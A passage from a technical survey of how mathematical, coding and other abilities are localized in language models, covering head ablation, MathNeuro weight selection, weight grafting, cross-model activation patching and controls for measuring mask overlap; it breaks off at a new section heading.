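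The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. The second assumption fails for two heads that can compensate for each other, because the search can detect them only when both are off. With 2% of heads off in each test, a particular pair has about a 0.04% chance of being off together in one test and a 4% chance over 100 tests, so the search will usually miss it. A related method, ProxySPEX, estimates interactions between heads but needs more tests. Bair and colleagues got about the same GSM8K drop from 300 tests over the whole model as from 500 ProxySPEX tests over only three layers.

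### Results for mathematics and code

Bair and colleagues applied the method to six instruction-tuned models, using GSM8K for mathematics and MBPP for code. The losses below are averages over three runs with different random seeds:

| Model | GSM8K intact | Points lost | Share lost | MBPP intact | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% | 22.8 | 69% | 32.2% | 6.9 | 21% |
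| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 40.8 | 62% | 46.2% | 10.4 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 40.6 | 52% | 58.4% | 11.7 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 31.7 | 50% | 53.6% | 49.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6% | 60.5 | 73% | 37.6% | 34.9 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.8% | 23.3 | 51% | 36.0% | 36.0 | 100% |

Removing the mathematics heads lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, and removing the code heads lowered it by 0.7 to 3.7 points. The benchmarks were HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a text), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), ARC Challenge (school science) and MMLU (knowledge of many subjects).

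In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the loss in mathematics comes from two heads, L15H13 and L16H21 (head 13 of layer 15 and head 21 of layer 16, counting from zero). Removing just these two lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified both heads in a 2024 study of arithmetic, which found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second.

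Bair and colleagues found the same two heads when they repeated the search on Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations. Removing the heads chosen on GSM8K lowered the Arithmetic score by 60.2 points, and removing those chosen on Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2. This is good evidence that the heads do something mathematical, because the two benchmarks look quite different. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, did not show the same transfer. Removing its GSM8K heads cut the GSM8K score by more than two-thirds but the Arithmetic score by only 2 points, so those heads may do something else that GSM8K requires, such as writing out a solution.

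Beyond the top two heads, the list depends on the search method. For GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues compared the top five heads from their search with the five that did the most damage when removed one at a time. On average, the lists shared a third of their heads after 100 tests and about half after 300. In a direct comparison, though, removing the heads chosen by each method did similar damage, lowering the score by 48.4 points with 100 tests and 47.9 with 1,024. They explain that only two heads matter much, so the rest of the list is mostly noise. The small question set adds to the noise because each of its 100 questions is worth a full point, so the search can't reliably rank heads whose removal lowers the score by only a point or two.

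These heads are necessary but not sufficient for mathematics. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, and the models performed poorly.

### Heads that every task needs

Some heads appeared in the search results for nearly every task. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads and excluded them from the task-specific lists. Most are among the last heads of the first or second layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing L1H29 alone lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on general tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing L0H3 lowered scores by 41 points in mathematics and 44 in code, but only 5 on general tasks.

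The models failed in strange ways without these heads. For example, Llama-3.1-8B without L1H29 often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and it answered every MBPP question with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. A model in this state would do badly on a mathematics test even if the parts that do mathematics still worked.

The largest result in the study, the 60.5-point drop in Qwen2.5-7B, could partly reflect damage to the model's general ability to write. Four of the five GSM8K heads that Bair and colleagues list for that model are in the first two layers, where the universal heads are. One of these four, L0H25, is also on the model's list for rhyming. GSM8K and rhyming both require the model to write text, whereas the general benchmarks only require it to choose among given answers. Testing the model on a non-mathematical task with long written answers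 would help settle this.

Li and Subramani found much less specificity when they looked at larger sets of units. They studied six tasks in five models and selected about 10% of all heads and MLP blocks for each task. Removing the units selected for a task lowered performance on it by only 0.7 points more than removing the units selected for other tasks, or 5.4 points more with a second selection method. The sets for different tasks contained largely the same MLP blocks. Bair and colleagues removed only five heads, after filtering out universal heads, and left the MLP blocks intact. The two results are compatible because a few heads can be fairly specific to a task even if most of the units it needs are shared with other tasks.

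The selected units also depended heavily on the selection method. For the same task, the two methods' sets overlapped by only 0.23 (shared units divided by all units in either set), while one method's sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### Does localization increase with model size?

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize abilities more strongly, because removing five heads lowers their scores by more points. Their GSM8K results support this only in part. The smallest Llama model lost 22.8 points and the other two lost about 41, but the smallest model scored only 32.9 before the removal. As a share of the intact score, the loss shrinks with size in the Llama models and shows no trend in the Qwen models. However, five heads are 1% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B and only 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, so a similar loss means that a smaller fraction of the larger model's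 heads is responsible.

The results for the 14B Qwen model are hard to interpret. Even with no units switched off, it scores well below the 3B model on GSM8K, which suggests that the scorer failed to recognize many of its answers.

There is better evidence for a different effect of size, which is that some smaller models depend on a single head for certain multiple-choice tests. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing head L0H14 lowered the MMLU score from 60.4% to 23.7%, about the level of random guessing. It had a similar effect on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The GSM8K score fell by only 1.3 points, and the score on ARC Challenge, which also has multiple-choice questions, did not fall. Llama-3.2-1B has a similar head, but Bair and colleagues found none in Llama-3.1-8B. The head seems to serve the question format that MMLU and WMDP share.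 A researcher who had tested only the biology questions might have concluded that it stored knowledge of biology.

### MathNeuro: individual weights instead of heads

An earlier method, MathNeuro, selects individual weights. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, score the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, by multiplying its size by the size of the input it receives:

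$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j^k\|_2$$

$X_j^k$ contains the values of input $j$ at all the tokens of text $k$. A weight of 0.2 whose input has length 50 scores 10, while a weight of 3 whose input has length 2 scores 6. The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking models by deleting their lowest-scoring weights. Christ and colleagues use the score to find the highest-scoring weights.

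Many weights that score high on mathematics also score high on ordinary text. Christ and colleagues therefore compute the scores twice, once on mathematics problems and once on a general dataset (either MMLU or the reading-comprehension test RACE). In each layer, they take the top K% of weights for mathematics and discard any that are also in the top K% for the general dataset.

They tested this on five models with one to eight billion weights. Setting the weights left after subtraction to zero nearly eliminated the models' ability to solve GSM8K problems, while MMLU and RACE scores fell about as much as when they zeroed the same number of random weights. Without the subtraction step, zeroing the top weights destroyed general ability as well. In Llama-3.2-1B, subtraction reduced the top 15% in each layer to 1.51% of the model's weights with MMLU, or 1.84% with RACE, so most of the weights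 that scored high on mathematics also scored high on general text.

The subtraction has a sharp cutoff. A weight that ranks just inside the top 15% for mathematics and just outside it for reading counts as specific to mathematics, even though its two scores are almost the same. The random control is also easy to beat, since random weights mostly have low scores and removing them should do little harm. A stricter control would remove the same number of high-scoring weights that the subtraction had excluded.

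Christ and colleagues found that the selected weights were spread roughly evenly across the layers and concluded that mathematical reasoning is distributed throughout the model. But MathNeuro takes the same percentage of weights from every layer before the subtraction, so the even spread is partly a result of the method.

Christ and colleagues also strengthened the selected weights. Multiplying them by 1.1 in the smaller models, or by 1.01 in Llama-3.1-8B, raised GSM8K scores by 3 to 6 points, a relative gain of 4% to 17%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the relative gain was 5% to 35%. General scores barely changed. The GSM8K evaluation used 200 questions, so a gain of 3 to 6 points is only 6 to 12 more correct answers. They also tried several multipliers and eight values of K and reported the best result, which tends to exaggerate a gain.

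### What later studies made of it

Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, applied MathNeuro to three models in English, German, French and Hindi. Zeroing the selected weights again hurt mathematics much more than general tasks. Strengthening them was less successful. In English, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's score by up to 9.7% of its original value, but changes in the larger models ranged from a loss of 1.4% to a gain of 2.4%. Most of the newly correct answers came from fixing calculation slips, with the reasoning largely unchanged. This could explain the small gains in larger models, which make fewer such slips. Shomali and colleagues also suspect that a multiplier of 1.01 was too weak for those models.

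They then zeroed random portions of the selected weights. The damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights removed, and which ones were removed mattered little. This may be compatible with the finding that two heads are responsible for most of the ability, even though both studies included Llama-3.1-8B. An ability that needs many steps in series can fail at any of them. Removing two heads might break one step completely, while zeroing scattered weights weakens many steps a little.

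In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed MLP neurons from models fine-tuned for one subject, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on mathematics prompts than on everyday dialogue and reading-comprehension prompts, divided by how much its activity varied. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of neurons destroyed the model's mathematical performance, while removing the lowest-scoring 10% reduced its GSM8K accuracy only from 94.5% to 92.2%.

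Removing the high-scoring neurons left performance on dialogue and reading fairly stable. However, performance was measured by how similar the answers were in meaning to the original model's, which is a looser test than checking whether they were correct.

### Zeroing puts the model in unusual states

Later layers can depend on a head's output even if it carries no information about the question. Suppose one number in the output is always between 9.5 and 10.5. Later layers have adapted to a value near 10, and only the small variation around it could help with a particular problem. Setting the number to zero removes that variation, but it also shifts the input of every later layer by about 10. The drop in accuracy then includes the effect of giving those layers an input they never received in training.

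Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of texts, in this case about 10. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared mean ablation with zero ablation by searching for small submodels that could still do a task. With zero ablation, a submodel had to keep more components to perform well.

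An average can be an unnatural value too. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using training to find the constant replacement value that does the least damage. The remaining damage better measures the information the component provided. By this standard, most of the damage from zeroing or averaging came from the unsuitable replacement value.

Bair and colleagues checked their main result with mean ablation. Replacing the outputs of the top five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B with their averages lowered the GSM8K score by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 points when the outputs were set to zero. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation. So the choice of zero does not explain most of the effect in either study, though neither group tried the optimal constant.

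### Other units can make up for the loss

Ablation can also understate a unit's importance, because other parts of the model may compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes models in which removing one attention layer caused another to compensate, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation for many heads in later layers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding the compensating heads by first removing the main heads for a task and then measuring how much more the others contribute. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, has eight known backup heads for the well-studied task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. When the researchers ranked heads by removing them one at a time, a backup head outranked an ordinary one 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they removed the three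 main heads first, this rose to 94%.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one at a time, from a model with 410 million weights. The backup response, which compensates for the missing heads, increased as more were removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a "backup" component was usually already active before the failure, but working in the opposite direction. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score of the correct answer and a later component always subtracts half of what the head added, leaving a net contribution of 2. Without the head, the later component has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4, and the component seems to have repaired half the damage.

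Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false statements in four models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the model's signal for true or false, and weakened that signal gradually instead of removing it at once. A component that switches on after a failure should stay flat until the signal gets low enough. Instead, the contributions of 68 of 81 later components changed in a nearly straight line:

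$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is the support that component $r$ gives to the correct answer. The signal strength $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The slope $\gamma_r$ of $E_r$ against $\lambda$ was negative for 52 of the 68 components, so these components supported the correct answer more as the signal weakened. Zeroing a neuron sets $\lambda$ to a value that varies between prompts, so zeroing two different neurons may remove different amounts of signal.

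Their experiments cover short true-or-false answers and, in GPT-2 small, the name task. In long mathematical solutions, a model has more chances to recover from an error or compound it, so compensation may work differently.

### A lost format can look like a lost skill

Shomali and colleagues scored GSM8K replies in two ways. The strict scorer accepts an answer only if it follows a set phrase, while the flexible one looks for a number anywhere in the reply. With no units switched off, Qwen3-4B, another Alibaba model, scored 73.5% in English with the strict scorer and 81.5% with the flexible one.

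Zeroing about 16,000 weights that MathNeuro had selected in this model raised its strict score in English substantially but its flexible score only slightly. The model had mostly become better at copying the format of the worked examples in its prompt. Its solutions also got shorter, so fewer were cut off at the length limit. Conversely, removing a head that handles the answer format would lower the strict score even if the model still solved the problem.

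Siam and colleagues saw a related failure in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. After they removed the 30% of neurons least specific to mathematics, 99.7% of its replies ended in endless repetition. The model still got 68.7% of the problems right, because it often gave the answer before the repetition began. Scoring the last number in each reply could have given a very different result.

Reporting both kinds of score and reading a sample of the failed answers would catch most such cases. Testing the same heads on a second benchmark with a different format also helps, as the Arithmetic results did for Llama-3.1-8B.

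### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

MathNeuro and the compressed sensing method each examine one finished model, so they cannot show whether a head such as L15H13 acquired its role in pretraining or in fine-tuning. Siam and colleagues studied models fine-tuned for mathematics and code, but they did not run the same test on the base models.

Some evidence suggests that these abilities come from pretraining. Christ and colleagues found that MathNeuro could also isolate mathematical weights in Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with no instruction tuning. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more directly in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. They adapted RoBERTa, an older language model, to tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, but trained only a few extra input vectors and left the model's own weights unchanged. Some neurons' activations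 predicted the correct label almost as well as the whole adapted model did. Adding noise to those neurons hurt accuracy much more than adding noise to random ones. The neurons were still more predictive than chance when the extra vectors were random, so they probably acquired the skill in pretraining. These were simple classification tasks, so the result may not carry over to multi-step mathematics.

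A first step would be to run the same ablation on the base model and the fine-tuned one. If removing L15H13 hurts both about equally, the head probably acquired its role during pretraining. If it hurts only the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning may have changed the head, or it may have changed other layers so that they now use the head's existing output. Ablation can't distinguish these two cases, but copying the head's fine-tuned weights into the base model could.

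## Copying units between models to see whether the ability follows

To test whether a set of units is sufficient for a fine-tuned ability, researchers copy the units' weights (grafting) or their outputs on a particular text (cross-model activation patching) from the fine-tuned model into the base model. They then measure how much of the fine-tuned model's improvement the base model gains. The two methods can give different results for the same unit.

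### Copying weights and copying activations

Grafting creates a new model, which then runs normally. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights of the base and fine-tuned models, the grafted model is

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + m \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for each weight to copy and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A mask of all zeros gives the base model, and a mask of all ones gives the fine-tuned model.

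In activation patching, the researcher runs both models on the same text and replaces some of the base model's activations with the fine-tuned model's. The base model's weights don't change, and its later layers use the new values.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) applies patching and grafting to attention heads, using an early and a late version of the same model. Patching copies a head's output from the late version into the early one. Grafting copies the head's weights instead, so the head computes its output from the early version's activations.

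In the earlier example, the row (10, 0) is the same in both models but has different outputs. Copying the row would change nothing, whereas patching its output would pass the difference on to later layers. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that a patch also overwrites everything earlier layers had contributed at that point, so it can't show whether a component computed the new information or only passed it along.

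### Grafting 0.01% of the weights

Panigrahi and colleagues introduced grafting to locate skills. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has about 100 million weights, separately on each of 13 classification tasks. These included judging whether a review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether two questions mean the same thing.

They then searched for the smallest useful mask. Gradient descent can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones directly, so they let each entry take any value in between:

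$$m = m_0 \odot (1 - \sigma(S)) + (1 - m_0) \odot \sigma(S)$$

The starting mask $m_0$ contains the weights that changed most in fine-tuning. $S$ has one adjustable number per weight, which the function $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. A value near 0 keeps the starting choice for that weight, and a value near 1 reverses it. The search adjusted $S$ for 100 gradient steps to reduce the grafted model's errors on the task, while both models' weights stayed fixed.

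The resulting masks contained at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. With the larger of two training sets, every grafted model kept at least 95% of its fine-tuned model's score. Average scores fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on sentence-pair tasks. GPT-2 needed 0.05% of its weights for a similar result.

The 95% figure includes correct answers that a model could get by guessing. On QNLI, a yes-or-no task about whether a passage answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%, so the graft kept 96% of the original accuracy. Guessing would score about 50%, and the graft kept 91% of the accuracy above that level.

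At small sizes, the optimized masks did much better than random masks or masks of the weights that had changed most. Small masks worked for models fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent, but when Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, the same search found no small mask that performed well. Small masks worked again when they penalized the total change in the weights during fine-tuning. Whether a skill fits in a few weights therefore depends partly on the training method.

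They also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and searched for a mask for each. The masks barely overlapped, though those for similar tasks overlapped somewhat more. Masks this small would rarely overlap even by chance, so grafting is a more informative test. Grafting one task's weights improved that task and a few similar ones but not the rest. Combining the masks for several tasks kept about 70% of the improvement on those tasks.

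### From single labels to long answers

A classification task ends after one prediction, but a mathematical solution may run to hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it, so small losses in accuracy can build up. If a grafted model got each step right 95% of the time, it would get all 20 steps of a solution right only 36% of the time.

Nief and colleagues came slightly closer to testing generation. They taught four models invented facts about which actors appeared together in films, then asked the models to complete sentences with the second actor's name. Their grafts used the fine-tuned weights only at certain tokens. Using these weights at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly matched the fine-tuned model, while using them at all the other tokens gave accuracy near zero. This is evidence that the fine-tuned weights at those two positions are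 both sufficient and necessary, but the answers were short, and an answer counted as correct if the right token was among the model's top five predictions.

Results on long mathematical answers are less clear. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, copied the attention output matrices from a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model it was fine-tuned from. These matrices had changed more than the other attention matrices. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition exam, rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, close to the reasoning model's 23.3%. Copying the query, key and value matrices lowered accuracy to zero, as did copying the MLP matrices.

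The rise from 6.7% to 20.0% is a difference of only four problems. In models with seven billion weights or more, copying the output matrices made answers longer but didn't notably improve accuracy. Shao and Wu suspect a mismatch with the normalization weights, but copying those as well didn't help.

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, copied individual weights from a reasoning model into the base Qwen2.5-7B. They ranked the weights by gradient, which measures how much a small change in a weight would affect the model's errors. Copying the 10% with the lowest gradients gave a GSM8K score of 83.2%, while copying those with the highest gradients made the model collapse. They conclude that reasoning lies in low-gradient weights.

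Another explanation is that copying low-gradient weights does less damage. The general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.6% in the ablation study by Bair and colleagues, so weights copied from a reasoning model would not have to add much to reach 83.2%. A smaller low-gradient graft scored 70.8%, which suggests that the copied weights add something. Copying a random 10% of the weights would show whether it matters that the copied weights have low gradients.

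### A larger test with layer spans

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test on generated mathematics in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families, each set containing a base, an instruction-tuned and a reasoning model. They copied runs of neighboring layers from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned one, which is much coarser than copying single weights.

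To choose the layers, they:

1. Ran 87 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, through the base and reasoning models.
2. Measured how similar the activations were between every pair of recording points within each model.
3. Reduced each model's similarity map to one coordinate per layer.
4. Selected a run of layers where this coordinate differed most between the models. The run covered 15% to 35% of the network.

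On average, the grafts raised accuracy by 3.2 points on the 87 problems, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. Equally wide grafts that left out the selected layers lowered accuracy on average. With the selected grafts, the receiving model still solved 91.9% of the problems it could solve before, compared with 82.2% with the others.

The other 413 problems in MATH-500 served as a held-out test. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five of the six models and fell by 1.0 point in the sixth. These gains are small and come from a single run. One model improved after receiving layers from a reasoning model that scored worse than it did on these problems, so the graft didn't simply transfer a better model's accuracy.

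Reasoning models write longer solutions, and extra length alone might explain a gain, so Lee and colleagues made five ungrafted models keep writing whenever they stopped early. On the 87 problems, the graft beat both lengths of forced continuation in three models, but the shorter continuation beat the graft in the other two. On AIME, the graft did better in four of the five. Length probably explains some of the improvement, but not all.

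A separate experiment swapped layers 13 to 18 between a medical model and its instruction-tuned parent. The medical layers raised the parent's score on a medical exam from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two-thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. But giving the medical model its parent's layers didn't lower its score, which was 73.8%. The changes in these layers therefore gave the parent much of the ability, but the medical model could maintain its score with only the changes in its other layers.

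### Entity tracking: the same heads before and after

If fine-tuning strengthens an ability the base model already has, the units that carry out the ability may differ from the units whose changes improved it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, using entity tracking, which means keeping track of which properties belong to which things in a text. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and then asked for the contents of one box with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the".

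They found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task as well as the entire model when they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions:

| Model | Fine-tuning | All heads | The 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
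| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored 1% or less. The original 72 heads therefore still accounted for most of the performance after fine-tuning, but for only 7 of the 16 points by which Goat-7B improved on Llama-7B. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in the two arithmetic models, they found larger sets of 175 heads that included most of the original ones.

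The heads work in a chain. One group reads the structure of the text. A second detects the right object's position in the list, and a third passes that position to the end of the prompt. The last group, called Value Fetchers, uses the position to retrieve the object. The groups had the same roles in all four models.

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find which step had improved. They ran Llama-7B while replacing the outputs of one group of heads with those from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B on the same prompt. Patching the Value Fetchers brought Llama-7B up to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Patching the heads that transmit the position also helped substantially, so the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to better handling of position.

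The Value Fetchers come last in the chain, so their outputs reflect every improvement before them. The result shows that the improvement passes through these heads, but fine-tuning could have changed the Value Fetchers themselves, the heads that supply them, or the MLP blocks in between. Copying the Value Fetchers' weights into Llama-7B would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

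In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning often leaves old abilities intact and adds a small change on top, which they call a wrapper. They tested this mainly on small transformers whose abilities they could control.

In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model to count letters in strings, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, the model seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and made the model worse at its new task. A simple classifier could still read the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's activations.

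Models trained to write children's stories showed something similar. Fine-tuning them to stop using plot twists reduced twists to 12% of stories with the most effective method. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, twists appeared in 44% or 56% of stories, depending on the learning rate used in the earlier fine-tuning. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. The fine-tuned models seem to have kept some of the ability they no longer showed.

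These experiments don't show that fine-tuning always works this way. In the counting study, the models could use an existing ability as a shortcut, and higher learning rates or data without the shortcut changed them more deeply. The entity-tracking study used a real language model but tested only one task. Neither study involved training close to the scale of Qwen2.5-Math's, which used a trillion further tokens. Training on that scale could build new mechanisms as well as strengthen old ones.

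### The change and the mechanism can be in different places

If the wrapper account is right for a particular model, different tests will find different units even when they all work correctly. Grafting will find the wrapper, because the base model already has everything else. Ablation will also find the older units that the wrapper depends on. Activation patching can find any point that the improved signal passes through.

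In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared copying weights with copying outputs. They studied base and instruction-tuned Llama models on tasks with a simple rule, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. For each head and MLP neuron, they copied either its weights or its output into the base model and measured how far this moved the model's activations in a direction associated with following the instruction.

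On the capital-letters task, copying outputs identified mostly heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while copying weights identified mostly neurons in early layers. The two lists overlapped little. Ablating a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had larger effects in both tests.

A plausible explanation is that the neurons produce a signal and the heads gather and pass it on. To check this, Sun, Zhang and colleagues traced which neurons supplied the top 20 heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the neurons supplying the best-matching head had an average overlap of 54% across six tasks with the neurons found by copying weights. The heads and early neurons therefore seem to be parts of one process, with the most important training changes concentrated in the neurons.

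The units that changed most are not necessarily the best ones to copy. Lee and colleagues found almost no relation between their layer coordinate and the amount of weight change in each layer (median rank correlation −0.014). They also built grafts of equal width around the layers that had changed most, which did worse than grafts of the selected layers in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

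Researchers can also guess wrong about the mechanism. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes patching only the fine-tuned model's "Fourier-plane" coordinates, which form a circular code, into the base model. This raised accuracy from 36.3% to just 37.3%. Patching a small set of directions in which the two models' activations differed raised accuracy to 73.0%. With 16 such directions, the patched model reached 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance, so most of the useful change lay outside the expected code.

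### Controls for a copying test

A graft needs a comparison with random masks of the same size, because random masks can also recover part of an improvement. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On a flower-recognition dataset, keeping the fine-tuned weights in one chosen component recovered 63% of the improvement in loss, the model's training error. Ten random masks with the same number of weights in each layer each recovered about 34%.

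Larger masks are more likely to work by chance. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the researchers trained only the weights inside a mask. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 22.7% on MATH-500 before training and 56.4% when they trained every weight.

| Share of weights trained | Chosen mask | Random masks |
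|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7% | 23.2% |
| 1% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 47.6% |

A random 5% mask was enough for most of the gain. This experiment measures where new training can succeed, not where earlier training put an ability. But it shows why results for 5% or 10% masks mean little without a random mask for comparison.

An optimized mask raises another problem, because choosing which weights to copy could itself be a form of training. There are about $2^{125{,}000}$ ways to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million, so a mask can hold about 125,000 bits of information. A few thousand yes-or-no training labels hold only a few thousand bits. In principle, the search could memorize every label even if the fine-tuned weights contained nothing useful.

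Testing on held-out examples rules out pure memorization, but the search itself could still learn the task in a way that generalizes. Running the same search on a model fine-tuned for an unrelated task would help check this. If it found an equally good mask, the search would be creating the skill instead of locating it. The AdamW result gives some reassurance about Panigrahi and colleagues' method. There, 100 steps of the same search failed on models that had learned the task, so the search evidently can't build the skill from every set of weight changes.

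Researchers have also trained the weights along with the mask. Panigrahi and colleagues retrained the selected weights from their original values, and accuracy on QNLI rose from 84.7% to 87.4%. The same retraining lowered accuracy on SNLI, a different dataset about how pairs of sentences relate, from 80.1% to 66.4%, so the retrained weights had learned something different from the grafted ones. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, found that adjusting weights and mask together gave 2.4 to 2.9 times the sparsity of adjusting the mask alone. Some of that sparsity comes from moving the behavior into fewer units, so it doesn't show where ordinary fine-tuning had put the behavior.

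Activation patching needs its own controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two: patching random heads outside the suspected set, and taking activations from a different prompt that follows the same rule. If activations from an unrelated algebra problem help as much as those from the problem being solved, they probably carry something general, such as a tendency to write out steps.

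A patched model can also behave like neither of its sources. In an experiment in *Represented but misread* (2026), a base model scored −0.48 after receiving activations from its SFT version, which itself scored only −0.04. A base model that improves beyond the fine-tuned one may just be reacting to an unfamiliar mixture, and patching in both directions helps reveal such effects.

A copying test should include a prompting baseline. If a few worked examples in the prompt raise the base model's score as much as the copied units do, the units may have supplied only an answer format or a tendency to write out each step.

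## Overlap between mathematics, science and code, and between languages

A researcher can make one mask from English algebra problems and another from Arabic chemistry problems, then count the units that appear in both. If each subject or language had its own part of the model, the masks would share few units. To interpret the count, the researcher needs to compare it with the overlap expected by chance and the overlap found when repeating the same measurement.

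### What counts as a large overlap

Two masks of $k$ units each, chosen at random from $N$ units, have an expected overlap of $k/N$, which is 1% for top-1% masks and higher for larger ones. *Less is MoE* (2026) reports a 65.3% overlap between the units kept when pruning a model for GSM8K and those kept for MATH. If the pruning kept half of all units, random sets would overlap by 50% on average.

Some studies instead report Jaccard similarity, which is the number of units shared by both masks divided by the number that appear in at least one. When two masks have the same size and an overlap of $o$, their Jaccard similarity is $o/(2-o)$. An overlap of 68% gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.52, and an overlap of 25% gives 0.14.

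Overlap also has a ceiling below 100%, because two samples of the same kind of text give somewhat different masks. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this ceiling in six models in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. A mixture-of-experts model divides its MLP blocks into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Zhou and colleagues took nine groups of text, such as mathematics, code, medicine and Chinese, and split each into two sets of 64 documents. They then ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the block's output. The top-1% masks from two halves of the same group overlapped by 51% to 68%, depending on the model, while masks from different groups overlapped by 8% to 13%. An overlap of 50% between two subjects would therefore be close to the most this method could find.

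Chance overlap rises if both masks draw on the same small part of a model. Zhou and colleagues correct for this with a formula that counts the units from each part separately:

$$\text{expected overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_g \frac{c_g\,c'_g}{n_g}$$

Here part $g$ has $n_g$ units, and the two masks contain $c_g$ and $c'_g$ of them. In the study, the parts are experts. For 6.25% masks in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the simple chance level is 6.25%, but the corrected level is 37.7% because the top neurons cluster in a few experts. Masks from two samples of the same text overlapped by 66.1%, well above both chance levels.

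### English and Arabic, mathematics and science

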